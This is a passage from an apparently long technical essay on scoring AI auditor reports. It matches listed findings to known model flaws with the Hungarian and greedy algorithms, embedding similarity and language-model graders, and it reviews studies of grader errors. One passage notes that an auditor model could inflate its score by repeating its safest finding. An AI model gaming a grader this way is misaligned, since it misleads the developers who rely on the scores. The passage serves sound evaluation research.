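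At worst, greedy pairing finds half as many valid matches as the best solution, because each pair it takes can block at most two of that solution's pairs. If items match only when they mean exactly the same thing, greedy pairing finds as many matches as any other method. It loses matches only when meanings partly overlap, as they often do in descriptions of behaviour.

The Hungarian algorithm solves the problem exactly. It works with costs, which here are 1 minus the similarity, and looks for the cheapest complete pairing. On the small table it goes like this:

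1. The costs are 0.10 and 0.15 for flattery, and 0.20 and 0.70 for deference.
2. Subtract the lowest cost in each row from the whole row. This leaves 0 and 0.05 for flattery, and 0 and 0.50 for deference. Both zeros are in the column of the broad finding, so only one flaw can use its zero.
3. Subtract the lowest cost in each column from the whole column. This leaves 0 and 0 for flattery, and 0 and 0.45 for deference.
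4. Choose zeros that share no row or column. Flattery gets "praises the user too much", and deference gets the broad finding.

Every complete pairing uses exactly one cell from each row and column, so subtracting the same number from every cell in a row or column lowers every pairing's total equally and doesn't change which total is lowest. No remaining value is negative, so no pairing can have a lower total than one made entirely of zeros. In larger tables, these subtractions may not produce such a pairing, so the algorithm keeps adjusting the rows and columns until one appears.

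The Jonker-Volgenant algorithm reaches the same optimum by adding items one at a time and rearranging earlier pairs where that helps. In the small table, it might first pair flattery with the broad finding at 0.90. When it adds deference, it compares two options: pairing deference with the free finding at 0.30, or pairing deference with the broad finding at 0.80 and moving flattery to the free finding at 0.85. In longer lists, one such move can force another, and the algorithm looks for the chain of moves that gives the highest total score.

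The running time of both algorithms grows roughly with the cube of the list length. For lists of a few dozen items, the running time is negligible, especially compared with a single call to a language model, so speed is rarely a good reason to prefer greedy pairing.

Evaluators don't need to write these algorithms themselves, because SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function that solves the assignment problem. By default it minimises the total, which is right when lower scores mean better matches. An evaluator who gives it similarity scores has to switch on its option to maximise, or it will return the worst pairing, which for the auditor's table has no valid matches.

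### Dummy items and the match threshold

The basic Hungarian algorithm needs a square table. If one list is longer, the usual fix is to pad the shorter one with *dummy items* that score zero with every item in the longer list. The auditor's table needs one dummy flaw, and whichever finding pairs with it is left unmatched.

In *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026) used this method to compare how a statistical model and a language model labelled the emotional phases of a conversation. The two models often used different numbers of labels. Ragu and Jonelagadda counted how often each pair of labels fell on the same utterance, padded the table with zeros to make it square, ran the Hungarian algorithm, and discarded any pair that contained a dummy. SciPy's function accepts rectangular tables, so its users can skip the padding.

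Dummy items of this kind pair only with the surplus items on the longer list. Every item on the shorter list still gets a real partner, even if the match is poor, which is how the data leak was paired with "writes overlong answers". The match threshold solves this by letting items on both lists stay unmatched.

It matters when the grader applies the threshold. Consider two reference items and two candidate items with these scores:

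| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Reference B | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The two pairs at 0.45 give the highest total, 0.90, while the other pairing totals 0.70. If the grader solves the assignment first and then applies the threshold of 0.5, it rejects both pairs and finds no match, even though A and candidate 1 are a valid match that greedy pairing would have found. The grader should instead set every score below the threshold to zero before running the algorithm, then ignore any pair that scores zero.

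The pairing with the highest total score doesn't always have the most matches, since two matches at 0.95 add up to more than three at 0.55. An evaluator who only wants to count matches can replace every valid score with 1 and every other score with 0. The algorithm then finds as many matches as possible. *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* covers this simpler version, in which people either qualify for a job or don't, and shows how to reduce the general problem to it. The simpler version also suits language-model graders that answer yes or no for each pair.

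### Rules that evaluators use

Many evaluators skip the assignment problem and take the best match for each item. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-TA*, built a system of language models that finds themes in group discussions with parents of children with a heart condition. To compare its themes with those of human researchers, they take the highest cosine similarity for each human theme, do the same for each model theme, and average the two results:

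$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j s_{ij} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i s_{ij}\right)$$

There is no threshold, and the same theme can be the best match for any number of others.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, took the best match in one direction only. Their task was close to the auditor's, since they tested whether automatic methods could rediscover known weaknesses of language models. A weakness was a school maths skill or exam subject in which the model got at least a third of its answers wrong. o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rated how well each generated description matched each known weakness, on a scale from 1 to 5. They took the highest rating for each known weakness and averaged these ratings to get the score.

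By this measure, the simple method of showing GPT-4o a model's mistakes and asking what they had in common scored as high as 4.47, while an earlier method that groups questions by their embeddings never scored above 3.25. On the simple method's descriptions, o3-mini's ratings differed from a person's by only 0.051 on average. But the score measures only recall, so an additional description can raise it but never lower it, even if the description is false. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to compare the full sets of descriptions.

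The auditor's table shows how differently these rules treat extra items. Suppose the auditor adds ten copies of "praises the user too much", or ten unrelated findings with the same scores as "writes overlong answers":

| Rule | Original report | Ten repeats added | Ten unrelated findings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each known flaw, averaged | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Best match in both directions, averaged | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
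| F1 with one-to-one assignment | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The first two rows are average similarities and the last is an F1 score, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Taking the best match in one direction ignores all the additions. Taking it in both directions penalises unrelated findings but rewards repeats, because each copy is close to a real flaw and raises the average. An auditor trained on the two-way score would learn to repeat its safest finding. One-to-one assignment penalises unrelated findings and repeats equally, which is harsh on repeats but makes the score much harder to exploit.

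Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use greedy one-to-one pairing in *KnowledgeBerg*. They asked language models for complete lists, such as the 88 recognised constellations, and their reference lists have 5 to 161 items, with a median of 12. Software first pairs candidates with reference items that are identical apart from details such as capitals and spacing. A language model then sees the reference list and the remaining candidates, and decides whether each candidate means the same as any reference item. Finally, a greedy step pairs the accepted candidates with reference items, using each item at most once.

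Greedy pairing should do little harm here, because constellation names rarely have partly overlapping meanings. The larger risk is that the language model grader answers yes without identifying the matching reference item. Suppose a model lists both "Ursa Major" and "the Great Bear", which are the same constellation, and omits Orion. "Ursa Major" matches its reference item exactly, so the two are paired. The grader should also accept "the Great Bear", since its instructions allow for other names. If the greedy step uses only that yes, it could pair "the Great Bear" with Orion and give credit for a constellation the model left out. Asking the grader to name the matching reference item would prevent this.

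In their position paper on clinical interviews, Yi and colleagues recommend optimal assignment instead of the best-match rule that mostly the same team used in *Auto-TA*. They also recommend reporting the share of human themes with a match above a threshold and a redundancy score, defined as the average similarity among the model's themes.

Redundancy would be useful alongside Yi and colleagues' novelty rate, which counts model themes without a human partner. In the auditor's report, "agrees with whatever the user says" has no partner because flattery is already paired with another finding. The novelty rate would therefore count it as new, like "writes overlong answers". A high redundancy score would indicate that some of the apparent novelty is repetition. Yi and colleagues propose these measures without testing them.

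### When one item covers several

One-to-one assignment assumes that both lists divide their content the same way. If the auditor had reported "makes up references and leaks private data" as a single finding, it would have received credit for only one flaw, although it had found two.

In *Auto-TA*, Yi and colleagues list the two closest model themes for each of twelve human themes. One model theme, about seeking reassurance and clear communication from medical professionals, is listed for four of them, including being heard by clinicians, being properly informed, and partnership with the care team. A reader might reasonably say that the model captured all four in one broad theme, but one-to-one assignment would give it credit for at most one. The optimal assignment in the later position paper has the same limitation.

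Letting a finding match every flaw it covers, instead of only one, rewards vagueness. Suppose an auditor reports only that the model "behaves badly towards users", and a lenient grader matches this to all three known flaws. Precision and recall are both 1, so F1 is also 1. With one-to-one assignment, precision is still 1 but recall falls to 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. That is still generous for a useless report, but a better report can now score higher.

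How much this matters depends on whether the grader rejects vague items. There is a little evidence that a strict rating scale helps. Stringham and colleagues found that giving the methods a model's written reasoning sometimes lowered their scores. In those cases, the descriptions contained more general remarks about the problems' complexity and fewer specific concepts.

Splitting compound items before grading is usually the better solution. For example, "Makes up references and leaks private data" becomes two findings, and one-to-one assignment works again. A broad theme such as clear communication is harder to split because it has no natural parts. An evaluator can instead let that finding match several flaws, up to a limit such as two. The same software can handle a limit of two if the evaluator enters the finding's column twice. The evaluator then has to decide whether the finding counts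 once or twice towards precision, and should apply the same limit to every system being compared.

### How well pairing works on short factual lists

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran provide the best evidence on how often optimal pairing goes wrong. Their grader uses the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm to pair items by shared words. It has no match threshold because a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judges every pair.

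One question asks which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won. It won four. One model listed all four and wrongly added Best Visual Effects, so its precision was 4/5, its recall was 1, and its F1 was 0.89. Another listed all four but wrongly added Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound, so its F1 was 0.73. All of these awards share the word "Best", but this doesn't cause wrong pairings because the right partner shares every word.

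The 0.965 correlation between the grader's F1 and human F1 is based on 3,313 list items that people marked in answers from three models. For each model, the grader's average F1 was slightly lower than the human average. The language-model grader's marks matched the human marks on 92.8% of individual items. A rule that accepted any pair with a word-overlap score of at least 0.5 also did fairly well on these lists, matching the human marks 89.3% of the time.

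Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also checked the pairing and found that 3,303 of the 3,313 alignments (99.7%) were correct. Most of the items were wrong answers, with average precision by human marks between 16% and 39%, depending on the model. It usually makes no difference which partner a wrong answer gets, so the 99.7% slightly overstates how reliable the pairing is. But even if all ten mistakes involved the roughly 900 correct items, the error rate for those items would be only about 1%.

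They then replaced word overlap with similarity scores from MiniLM, the small embedding model, and regraded two models' answers to all 9,045 questions. Average F1 changed by less than 0.002. For Claude Opus 4.6, 91.3% of answers kept exactly the same score. Many of them could hardly have changed, since 39% of this model's answers had already scored zero.

Some of the remaining changes may not come from the pairing. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran the language model five times on the same answers, only 86.3% of the answers got the same score every time. Switching to MiniLM may therefore have had little more effect than running the same grader again. However, they deliberately allowed some randomness in the repeated runs, so the comparison is rough.

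The size of the language model also mattered little. Qwen 3.5 4B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, gave F1 scores that differed from the larger model's by 0.022 on average. A small language model can apparently judge two short facts well enough once an algorithm has paired them. This matters for the hypothesis about embedding models because a grader that needs little compute doesn't have to be an embedding model.

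For questions where order matters, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair items by position, first with first and so on, instead of solving the assignment problem. An extra item can then lower the score far more. If the right answer is A, B, C, D and a model writes X, A, B, C, D, every pair is wrong and F1 is 0, whereas optimal assignment would give 0.89. Pairing by position is reasonable for a ranking, but it can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the order from one that made a single mistake at the top.

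Short factual items, such as names, dates and titles, are easy to pair. People and models nearly always use the same words for them, so an item and its correct match share most of their words. Different items on a list also usually have different names, so an item rarely has more than one plausible match.

Neither is true of the auditor's list. "Makes up references" and "invents citations" have no words in common. Counting shared words would correctly pair "flatters the user" with "praises the user too much", but the other two known flaws share no words with any finding. The algorithm would have six equally good ways to pair them, and only two would match "invents citations" with "makes up references". In the other four, the right pair would never reach the language model, and F1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.29. Similarity scores that reflect meaning would be worth using here.

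## Asking one model to compare two whole lists

In whole-list grading, one prompt replaces the similarity table and the assignment algorithm, so grading the auditor's report takes one model call instead of twelve. Unlike the separate calls, this one includes both full lists, so the model can recognize that two findings both describe flattery and credit only one. However, the model might still use an item twice even if the prompt forbids it, an error that an assignment algorithm rules out.

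### What the model reads and returns

*MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models understand documents, uses a typical whole-answer grader. The grader is gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2026, which receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to grade. The prompt includes rules on numbers, units and list order, and an instruction to mark refusals as incorrect. The model returns a yes-or-no verdict, a score from 0 to 1 for partial credit, and a one-sentence reason.

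A grader like this does all four steps inside the model, if it does them at all. Instead of comparing "praises the user too much" with each known flaw, the model may form a general impression that the lists are similar.

Evaluators can learn more from other output formats than from a bare score. If the model returns a label for each known flaw, the evaluator can see which flaws it credited and calculate recall, but can't see which finding it matched to each flaw or how it treated the extra findings. If the model returns numbered pairs, such as "finding 3 matches flaw 2", software can reject any pair that reuses an item, count the leftovers and compute F1. Only the first two steps stay hidden. Since this format still takes one call, there's little reason to ask for a bare score.

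Requiring the model to point to specific items may also reduce false alarms. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had language models look for errors in answers that another system had written from a source. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer when they numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for each reported error.

The instructions also affect which mistakes the grader is likely to make. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang and colleagues tell their grader to accept translations and abbreviations, to reject partial overlaps that change the meaning, and to answer no when unsure. That last rule should prevent some false matches but also make the grader miss some true ones.

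### Five kinds of error

A whole-list grader can make several errors that have little to do with understanding the items. The auditor's report should get an F1 of 0.57, and each of the first four errors below raises that score. The last row uses a different report, which names all three known flaws and nothing else.

| Error | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra item gets credit | "Writes overlong answers" counts as right, although it matches no known flaw | 0.71 |
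| A missing item escapes notice | The grader leaves "reveals private data" out of the calculation | 0.67 |
| One item counts twice | Both findings about flattery earn credit | 0.71 |
| The grader invents a partner | "Writes overlong answers" counts as a match for "reveals private data" | 0.86 |
| The order of a correct list counts against it | The three known flaws appear in reverse order, and the grader rejects the list | 0 instead of 1 |

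Two of these errors produce the same score of 0.71, and errors can also cancel out. Suppose the grader fails to match "makes up references" with "invents citations", but reports a false match for the data leak. It still counts two matches, so F1 is still 0.57, which is the correct score even though one of the matches is wrong. An evaluator who compares only the grader's total scores with a person's would miss both errors.

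### Tests with extra items

Searches have found no study that directly tests the hypothesis by having language models and small embedding models grade the same lists as distractors are added. Several studies come close to testing part of it.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran make the most relevant remark, that whole-list grades correlate poorly with human grades, but their main text gives no figure. Correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 would both count as poor, but they would have very different implications.

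Their figures for the hybrid grader show that a language model can grade long lists of mostly wrong items well when software does the pairing. Answers from Qwen 3.5 122B averaged seven items, with an average precision of only 15.5% by human marks, but the grader's F1 still correlated with human F1 at 0.951. For GPT-5.4, whose answers averaged 5.4 items and 34.6% precision, the correlation was 0.974. The grading model, GPT-OSS-120B, dates from August 2025.

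*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 15 questions, each with a checklist of ten elements that an answer should contain. Each test answer includes a random subset of these elements. Each missing element has a 65% chance of being replaced by a distractor, such as a common misconception about the same sub-topic. A grader that merely rewards long answers on the right topic will therefore credit elements that aren't there.

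In one worked example, the answer contained five of the ten elements and one distractor. The language model rejected the distractor but gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. The answer did mention expansion in connection with another element, which may have caused the mistake. The other nine verdicts were correct. A single example can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a model can reject a distractor and still give credit for a missing element. The distractors only take the place of missing elements, so they never make an answer longer than the checklist.

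Embedding models can also lose accuracy when a list gets longer. *Image-text matching for large-scale book collections* (2024) matched photographed book spines with lists of books. It compared them using CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that turns images and texts into comparable vectors, and chose the pairs with the Hungarian algorithm. Accuracy was 98.4% when the list contained exactly the photographed books. It fell to 91.8% with a library's longer list, which meant about five times as many errors.

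The assignment algorithm also helped much less on the library's list, where CLIP with the algorithm was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than CLIP alone. When the two lists have equal length, every correct pair removes a possible mistake for the remaining books, but removing one title hardly helps when hundreds have no matching book.

This test used images, and every spine had a correct match on the list, so the system never had to leave one unpaired. The results don't show how a text embedding model would grade the auditor's report, but they are good evidence that extra items can affect embedding models.

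Kumar and colleagues at the AI company Hosho tested language models with irrelevant documents instead of extra list items. Putting the true source among ten irrelevant documents caused a modest drop, of 2 to 5 percentage points, in the share of errors the models found.

They also tried a small entailment model, which checks whether one statement follows from another text. With the source available, it found 92.7% of the errors, against 91.5% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, it barely beat chance, averaging 52.2% across erroneous and error-free items. This is a serious weakness for list grading, where the grader has to match "makes up references" with "invents citations". An entailment model also reads both texts together, so its successes are little evidence of how well embedding models would do.

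### When nothing on the list matches

A grader's tendency to invent matches is easiest to measure when no correct match exists. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) includes such cases. A language model sees a payment record, which often contains a garbled shop name, and 19 to 21 candidate merchants. It must choose one or report that none fits. Experts had accepted none of the candidates for 696 of the 2,000 records.

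| Grader | Released | Invented a match (of 696) | Found a true match (of 1,304) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2026 | 15 (2.2%) | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 18 (2.6%) | 95.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 39 (5.6%) | 91.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 40 (5.7%) | 93.6% |

To match these low error rates with 20 candidates, a pair-by-pair grader would need a per-pair error rate of 0.1% to 0.3%, far below the 2% in the earlier example. The candidates also weren't easy to reject, because a search system had retrieved them for each record.

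Some of the performance came from software that discarded any choice for which the model reported a confidence below 0.70 or a conflicting address. The table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because Gemma received 20 worked examples and a different prompt, while the others received no examples.

Huang and colleagues ran Muse Glimmer, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at higher reasoning-effort settings. These runs took 1.8 to 5.0 times as long, and none of the five comparisons showed a clear improvement in a score that weights precision more heavily than recall.

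Missed matches were harder to catch than wrong ones. Huang and colleagues combined Muse Glimmer and Gemma and kept only the labels on which both agreed, with a confidence threshold for each kind of label. When both chose the same merchant, they were wrong in 5 of 938 cases. When both found no match, they were wrong in 46 of 695, more than ten times the rate. For the auditor's report, this suggests that a second grading model would be good at confirming matches but much less useful for confirming that "writes overlong answers" has no counterpart.

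Choosing among 20 merchants is still simpler than comparing two lists, because the model places one record at a time and doesn't have to keep track of which merchants it has already used. *Schema Matching with Large Language Models* (2024) compared several ways to divide a list-matching task, in this case finding which columns in one database correspond to columns in another. The prompts contained either one column from each database, one column from one database and all the columns from the other, or all the columns from both. For the auditor's report, the first method would take twelve calls, the second three or four, and the third a single call.

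*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a paper about translating laws into formal rules, summarises the outcome. On nearly every dataset, showing the model one column and a set of candidates beat a baseline that compares spelling. Showing it isolated pairs or whole lists gave worse results.

If this applies to grading, it supports the worry about whole-list prompts, but it also suggests that showing a model one pair at a time can be a mistake. A model given only "flatters the user" and "agrees with whatever the user says" may reasonably match them. If it is also given "praises the user too much", it can identify that as a better match for "flatters the user". The models in this study date from mid-2024 or earlier, so newer ones may handle whole lists better. The baseline compared spelling rather than embeddings, so the study doesn't show which kind of model is better.

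### Checking an answer against a list of facts

The most extensive human checks come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its graders compare an answer of up to 400 words with a list of "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. One nugget for a question about the slave trade is that African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms.

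Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, gave this task to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Each prompt contained the question, an answer and at most ten nuggets. GPT-4o returned one label per nugget, in the same order: supported, partly supported or not supported. They told it not to explain the labels. The method measures only recall, which is half of whole-list grading, so false or irrelevant statements in the answer don't lower the score.

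NIST's assessors labelled the same answers by hand for 56 questions and 45 sets of answers. For 36 of the questions, the nuggets were machine-written drafts that assessors had edited. On those questions, the assessors marked 35.6% of the nuggets as supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2%. They agreed on "supported" for 23.8% of the nuggets and on "not supported" for 47.6%.

These figures imply that GPT-4o gave full credit to about two thirds of the nuggets that people had fully credited, and to only about 5% of the rest. So it erred mainly by being too strict. Much of the disagreement involved the middle label, which GPT-4o used for 18.7% of the nuggets and people used for 6.6%.

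The next year's results showed the opposite. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, for the same job. They report scores from human and automatic labelling for 20 systems, using the same edited nuggets and 22 questions for both. The score is the share of essential nuggets that an answer fully supports. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 systems higher than the human assessors did, averaging 0.34 against 0.25. For one system, the assessors' labels gave a score of 0.30 and GPT-4.1's gave 0.46.

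It isn't clear why the direction changed, because the model was different and the questions were also longer and more complex. Before relying on a recall of 0.34 from such a grader, an evaluator would have to compare a sample of its judgments with human labels, and do so again after changing the model or the kind of question.

GPT-4o's rankings match human rankings more closely than its scores match human scores. Pradeep and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When GPT-4o both wrote and assigned the nuggets, tau was 0.887 for the ranking of systems by average score on the questions with edited nuggets. Within a single question, tau averaged only 0.490, rising to 0.662 when GPT-4o assigned the human-edited nuggets instead. Pradeep and colleagues consider their fully automatic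 method inadequate for examining individual answers, which is what a developer reading one audit report needs to do.

Some of the disagreement may come from the human assessors. Only one assessor labelled each answer, so nobody knows how often two assessors would have disagreed.

### Order, counting and false alarms

*ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two errors by a language-model grader that a simple program would avoid. The benchmark's questions are about property in Chinese cities, and some of the answers are lists, such as all the facilities near a housing complex. The researchers graded four systems' answers with GPT-OSS-120B and with exact matching. GPT-OSS-120B rejected some correct lists because the items were in reverse order. When a question asked how many places there were, it also accepted answers that listed the places without giving a number.

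Even so, the two methods' total scores never differed by more than 0.31 percentage points, or about nine answers in a test set of roughly 2,900. This is weak evidence that the errors hardly matter, because they partly cancel in the totals. Rejecting correct lists lowers a score, and accepting wrong counts raises it. Partly correct lists also seem to have been rare, because giving partial credit for individual items raised the systems' scores by only about 0.3 points on average. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how the grader treats a list with a few extra items.

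Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that exact matching is the most reliable method for their benchmark. It suits answers that come from a database with standard names, but it would give every report of an auditor's findings a zero.

Language models also find faults in perfect copies. Reducto, a company that sells document-parsing software, tested seven models on this. It converted tables from documents into HTML, the code behind web pages, and then made a picture of each table from that code, so the picture and the code were certain to match. It then introduced one error into a copy of each table, such as a dropped column or a misspelled cell, which gave 538 clean pairs and 538 corrupted ones. Each model judged the content, structure and formatting of a pair in a single call.

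Models often had to trade one kind of error for another. GPT-5.6 Luna raised relatively few false alarms, but it had trouble detecting the planted errors. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rejected clean tables more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8 did. One clean table contained the misspelling "Pre-Primany" in both the picture and the code. Five models rejected it, because they read the picture as "Pre-Primary". (Apart from a Gemini model that Reducto doesn't identify further, all seven date from 2026.)

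A grader that silently corrects its input could make similar mistakes with lists, such as reading "refuses harmless requests" as the more familiar "refuses harmful requests". But Reducto's test compares pictures with code and doesn't separate added or missing entries from other content errors. I found no academic equivalent.

### Is "collapse" the right word?

A grader collapses if its scores stop tracking the correct scores once extra items appear. For example, if the auditor adds ten unrelated findings, its F1 should fall from 0.57 to 0.24, but a grader that collapses might leave its score unchanged. None of these experiments shows a language model doing that.

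"Collapse" is clearly wrong for matching one item against about 20 candidates, at least for the four models Huang and colleagues tested. Suppose an auditor finds half of the known flaws and also reports enough unrelated findings to give each flaw about 20 candidates. If the merchant results carried over, the grader would miss 4% to 9% of the flaws the auditor found and invent matches for 2% to 6% of the flaws the auditor didn't find. Measured recall would be roughly 47% to 50%, close to the true 50%, although some individual matches would be wrong.

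The word might turn out to be right for comparing two whole lists in one prompt. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's remark and the schema-matching result both point to a real weakness, but neither includes measurements showing that performance declines as a list grows. The difficulty could increase quickly with length. One record and 20 merchants make 20 possible pairs, while 20 known flaws and 50 findings make 1,000, and the model has to keep track of which items it has already used.

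The language-model error rates here come from lists of at most 21 items, and there are no measurements for lists of 50 or 100. Newer models may well do better than the ones tested. GPT-4o is now two and a half years old, GPT-4.1 is about 20 months old, and GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both more than a year old. Even the 2026 models in these tests aren't the strongest now available.

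## Why length, order and extra items affect a language model

To grade the auditor's report in one call, the model has to look for a finding that matches each known flaw, track which findings it has already used, detect that nothing matches "reveals private data", and count the items. Pair-by-pair grading leaves most of this to software.

### Finding a counterpart among lookalikes

The best-known evidence on distractors in long inputs is *Context Rot*, a Chroma report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber. Chroma sells a database for embedding-based search, so it benefits if customers believe that long prompts work badly. The researchers tested 18 models, including the leading ones of mid-2025. They asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was given in only one sentence of a long text. Then they added up to four distractors, such as a sentence about the best advice from a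 college professor.

One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. In tests without distractors, accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar. This is a concern for a grader matching pairs like "invents citations" and "makes up references". The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference.

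The longest texts filled each model's maximum input, which for some models is hundreds of pages. On short inputs, the models did well even when the question and the answer were dissimilar. Two lists of fifty findings fill only a few pages, so length alone probably isn't much of a problem for list grading. Lookalike items are more of a concern, because an auditor's findings often resemble one another.

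### Keeping track of what has been used

One-to-one matching requires the grader to remember that "praises the user too much" has already earned credit for flattery. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested something similar by asking models to count how often several words occurred in a paragraph. These are the results for paragraphs of at least 150 words:

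| Model | 1 word to count | 3 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 65% | 25% |

Malek and colleagues attribute the decline partly to poor tracking, but the scoring could also produce it. An answer is right only if every count is right, and a paragraph is scored as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Suppose a model gets each count right half the time, however many words it has to track. It would solve $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%, of the one-word paragraphs. With three words, an attempt succeeds with probability $0.5^3 = 0.125$, so it would solve $1 - 0.875^5$, or 49%. GPT-4o's drop from 100% to 50% could therefore happen even if tracking more words didn't make each count harder. With six words, the hypothetical model would solve 8% of paragraphs,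 fewer than GPT-4o did.

All of these models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with harder kinds of tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tracking tasks into four tiers. In the easiest, a variable gets a value once and keeps it. In the second, values can change, and in the third, a new value can depend on the old one. None of the pretrained models it tested, including leading commercial ones, reliably solved the third tier.

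Keeping track of which findings are used seems to belong to the easiest tier, because a finding, once used, stays used. It becomes harder if the model revises earlier pairs, as an assignment algorithm does when it moves "flatters the user" to another finding to make room for "defers to the user". The failures in the third tier are therefore little evidence that models can't follow a one-to-one rule.

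Writing out intermediate steps also helps models keep track of items. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to follow four objects through a series of swaps. Of 13 models that could run with or without written reasoning, 12 tracked more swaps with it, and the typical improvement was more than fourfold. A grader that writes "finding 3 matches flaw 2" before moving on can refer back to that match, while one that returns only a score has to track all its pairs at once without a written record.

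### Noticing what is missing

Models are much worse at noticing missing content than added content. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on the code.

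They also tested three of the models on poems with lines inserted instead of removed. F1 was about 99.5% for inserted lines, compared with 30% to 74% for missing ones. However, the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, which made them much easier to spot in a poem than an extra item like "Writes overlong answers" would be in a list of model flaws.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, which these models use to draw on earlier text. Each piece of text has a "key", and the model finds relevant pieces by comparing a "query" with all the keys. A missing line has no key, so no query can match it. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by about 36% on average. This fits the explanation, but a placeholder also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader.

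The problem persisted in 2026. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested graders of medical notes that an AI system writes from a recorded consultation. They made a flawed copy of each accurate note by removing, adding or altering one fact. The grader read the transcript and each version of the note, and the researchers measured how often it scored the flawed version lower, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. Eight versions of the grader reached between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. By contrast, in a different study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors.

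Grading a list against a reference should be easier than finding gaps without one, because the reference names everything that could be missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models do badly without a reference when they review sets of acceptable answers, such as synonyms, for missing members. The reviewers suggested about one addition per set even when the set was complete, but when two members were missing, they found them only 10–15% of the time. A more capable reviewer, GPT-5.1, added items more readily but was no better at finding the missing ones.

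Fox and colleagues also tested whether a list of facts helps. They compared several ways of using the same grading model on 131 notes with a missing fact:

| What the grader does | Score on missing facts |
|---|---|
| Gives the whole note one score | 0.570 |
| The same, with a list of about 38 facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One score, with extended reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
| One score, with both the list and extended reasoning | 0.699 |
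| Marks each of about 39 facts as present or absent | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from the first row to the last. Even with the list in its prompt, the grader gave the 198 test notes only four different scores. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an overall impression, whereas a grader that judges each fact separately has to change a verdict.

This is the closest evidence on how the layout of a grading task affects a language model, but the lists in the second and last rows weren't identical, and the second row comes from a single run. Fox and colleagues describe the checking step both as one call per note and as one call per fact, so it's unclear whether the grader needs separate calls or only separate verdicts. Even their best methods missed most of the flawed notes when each note came without an accurate version to compare it with.

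Checking facts one by one also made the grader worse at spotting added and altered content. On the full set of notes, a version of this method scored 0.795 on missing facts and 0.661 on added or altered ones, while the best whole-note grader scored 0.634 and 0.939. This is probably because the method looks up each fact from the transcript in the note but never checks the note for claims that the transcript doesn't support. A list grader that goes through only the reference list has the same problem. It will notice that the auditor missed the data leak, but may ignore the extra item "writes overlong answers". To catch both missing and extra items, the grader has to account for every item on both lists.

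### Counting items and finding their positions

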